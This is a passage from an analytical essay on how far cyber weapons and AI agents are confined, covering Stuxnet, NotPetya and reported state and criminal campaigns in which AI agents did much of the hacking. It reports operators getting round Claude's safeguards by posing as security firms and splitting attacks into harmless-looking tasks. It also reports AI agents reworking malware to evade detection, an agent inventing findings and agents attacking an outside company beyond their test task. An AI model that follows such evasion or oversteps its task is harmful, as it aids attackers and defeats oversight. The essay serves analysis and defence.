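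Stuxnet escaped its intended network anyway. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. Even a working cap on USB drives could allow this, because it limited how many computers each drive could infect, not how many were infected in total. If every infected computer passes the malware to one new drive, and every drive infects three more computers, the tenth round alone infects 59,049. Stuxnet could also spread over local networks, where the cap didn't apply.

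The limit on what Stuxnet attacked worked much better. Stuxnet did little on most of the computers it reached, and there is no well-documented case of it wrecking machinery outside Iran.

These limits suggest that the malware's makers cared about confining the damage, but they also had another motive, since malware that breaks only its target is harder to discover. David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that after the malware got out, President Barack Obama asked whether to shut the operation down and decided to continue. If so, he valued the limits but did not consider their failure a reason to give up the attack.

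### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, attackers released destructive malware, later called NotPetya, through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. It spread worldwide within hours through the internal networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and also hit Rosneft, a Russian state oil company. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

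The American and British governments attributed NotPetya to Russia's military, and in 2020 US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia denies responsibility.

NotPetya had no stop date and no check that confined it to Ukraine. The attackers could have been more selective. Researchers at the security company ESET found that the back door in the tax program collected each company's official identification number, so the attackers could tell which organizations they had reached. Craig Williams, a researcher at Cisco, thought the worldwide damage was deliberate, a warning to anyone who did business in Ukraine. Others consider it reckless. Either way, the people who released NotPetya seem to have cared little about protecting outsiders.

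Most of the $10 billion in damage fell on other countries. Russia suffered sanctions, criminal charges against its officers and some damage to its own companies, but no country went to war over it. A state that weighs only its own gains and losses can therefore tolerate a great deal of harm to others. The weapons that states gave up because they could not control them were different, since they often endangered their owners or had good substitutes.

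Neither piece of malware had an open-ended objective. NotPetya did one simple thing to every computer it reached, and it caused so much damage because nothing limited where it spread or how many copies it made. Giving self-copying software a narrow task is therefore not enough to limit the damage it does.

### A Chinese campaign run mostly by AI

AI agents can choose their next step based on what they find, which Stuxnet and NotPetya could do only in a very limited way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the first well-documented case of a state using AI agents on a large scale. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them.

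Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and decided when to go from looking at a network to breaking in, when to use stolen credentials, and what data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. A ten-minute review adds about 4% to a four-hour job. Waiting for human approval therefore hurts these spies much less than it would hurt a ship's crew with 83 seconds to stop a missile.

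The reviews were also useful to the spies because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks, though newer models may make such mistakes less often.

The group gave its agents narrow tasks partly to get around the supplier's safeguards, so its use of them does not show that it preferred bounded tasks. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, and the operators had to deceive it. They claimed to work for legitimate security companies and divided the attack into small jobs that looked harmless separately. A state using its own model, or any model without such safeguards, could hand over the whole mission.

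### Spies, criminals and students

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later cases, which involve both states and criminals:

| Operation | Who was behind it | What AI did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against about 30 organizations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | 80–90% of the tactical work | Targets, break-ins and what to steal |
| Spying on Ukraine and its supporters | Group linked to Russian intelligence | Much of the work, including keeping malware hidden | Each target |
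| Espionage from Changsha, China | Chinese-speaking operators, with no government named | Research and collection, even while the operators were away | Much of the hands-on work during break-ins |
| Data theft and extortion | Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one theft | General goals, and how to make money from the data |

In the Russian case, Anthropic's attribution fits public reporting about Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, changed the malware until it was undetected. This task has an end point, but it begins again after every detection. Doing it for months is much like maintaining air superiority, although a person still chose each organization to attack.

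The group in Changsha came closest to an open-ended objective. Its agents searched for exposed systems, and each search added targets for the next. Two of the operators were undergraduates. Some of the material the group collected matched Chinese intelligence interests, but that doesn't establish that a government gave the orders. The case shows that people will set up a search that keeps growing, but it is much weaker evidence that a state has asked for one.

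The criminals often gave their agents a general goal, such as getting data from many targets, and let them work until they had finished. Such a goal still has an end point. A small gang with AI can now do what once took a team of skilled hackers, which makes it look more like a state. Anthropic no longer considers skill a reliable sign of who is behind an attack.

Government warnings in late 2026 mostly do not distinguish between states and criminals. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) describes ARTEX, an open-source tool whose AI agents act on broad goals given in plain language, with little further human input. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that both criminals and states use it, and Microsoft has tied Chinese state-backed hackers to one of the attacks. In December, the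 FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX part of a shift toward "largely automated cyberattacks". Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI did not identify the people or groups responsible.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals fundamentally (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). This prediction is about the goals of hostile governments and gangs, who could pursue the same goals while giving their AI agents much broader instructions.

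Defenders are also relaxing requirements for human approval, but for narrow tasks. The FBI wants organizations to cut off stolen credentials and isolate infected systems automatically and have staff review these actions afterward, but it still wants people to approve payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). These defenders let the machine act quickly but give it little choice about what to do, as a ship's crew does with an automatic gun.

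### Why spies may want limits

Agents in cyber operations can exceed their task, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked an outside company during a July 2026 test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. If an intelligence service's agent entered the wrong network, it could expose an operation that took years to prepare.

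Even an agent that stays on its task can expose its owner by trying too many things. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found in November 2026 that current AI attack tools are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, although future tools may be stealthier. A criminal who attacks a thousand companies may not care if most of them notice, but a spy who wants to read one ministry's email for years has good reason to limit how much the agent does, even if the mission has no end date.

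### What secrecy hides

Outsiders learn about cyber operations mainly when something goes wrong. Researchers found Stuxnet after it had spread, and they might never have found it if it had stayed in Natanz. Suppose states run 100 operations, and 80 stay within their limits while 20 escape. If researchers discover 5% of the first group and half of the second, they will know about 4 contained operations and 10 escapes. Escapes would then make up 71% of the known operations but only 20% of all operations.

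Gaps in detection can also make states look more careful than they are. Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* notes that skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being watched. A government that wanted to give an agent an unlimited goal would have good reason to run the model on its own computers. The FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, which are often available to download.

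Western companies and governments report far more often on Chinese and Russian operations than on American or British ones, and a victim may keep quiet to avoid revealing what it has detected. So the lack of a published case of an American AI agent with a broad goal is very weak evidence that no such agent exists.

Investigators can seldom tell from a drone's wreckage what its commander wanted. Anthropic's reports can offer more direct evidence, because a company whose model carries out an attack can read some of the instructions. If other AI companies published the goals that state-linked users gave their agents, and whether those goals had a stopping point, researchers could compare them directly, though the comparison would leave out agencies that use their own models.
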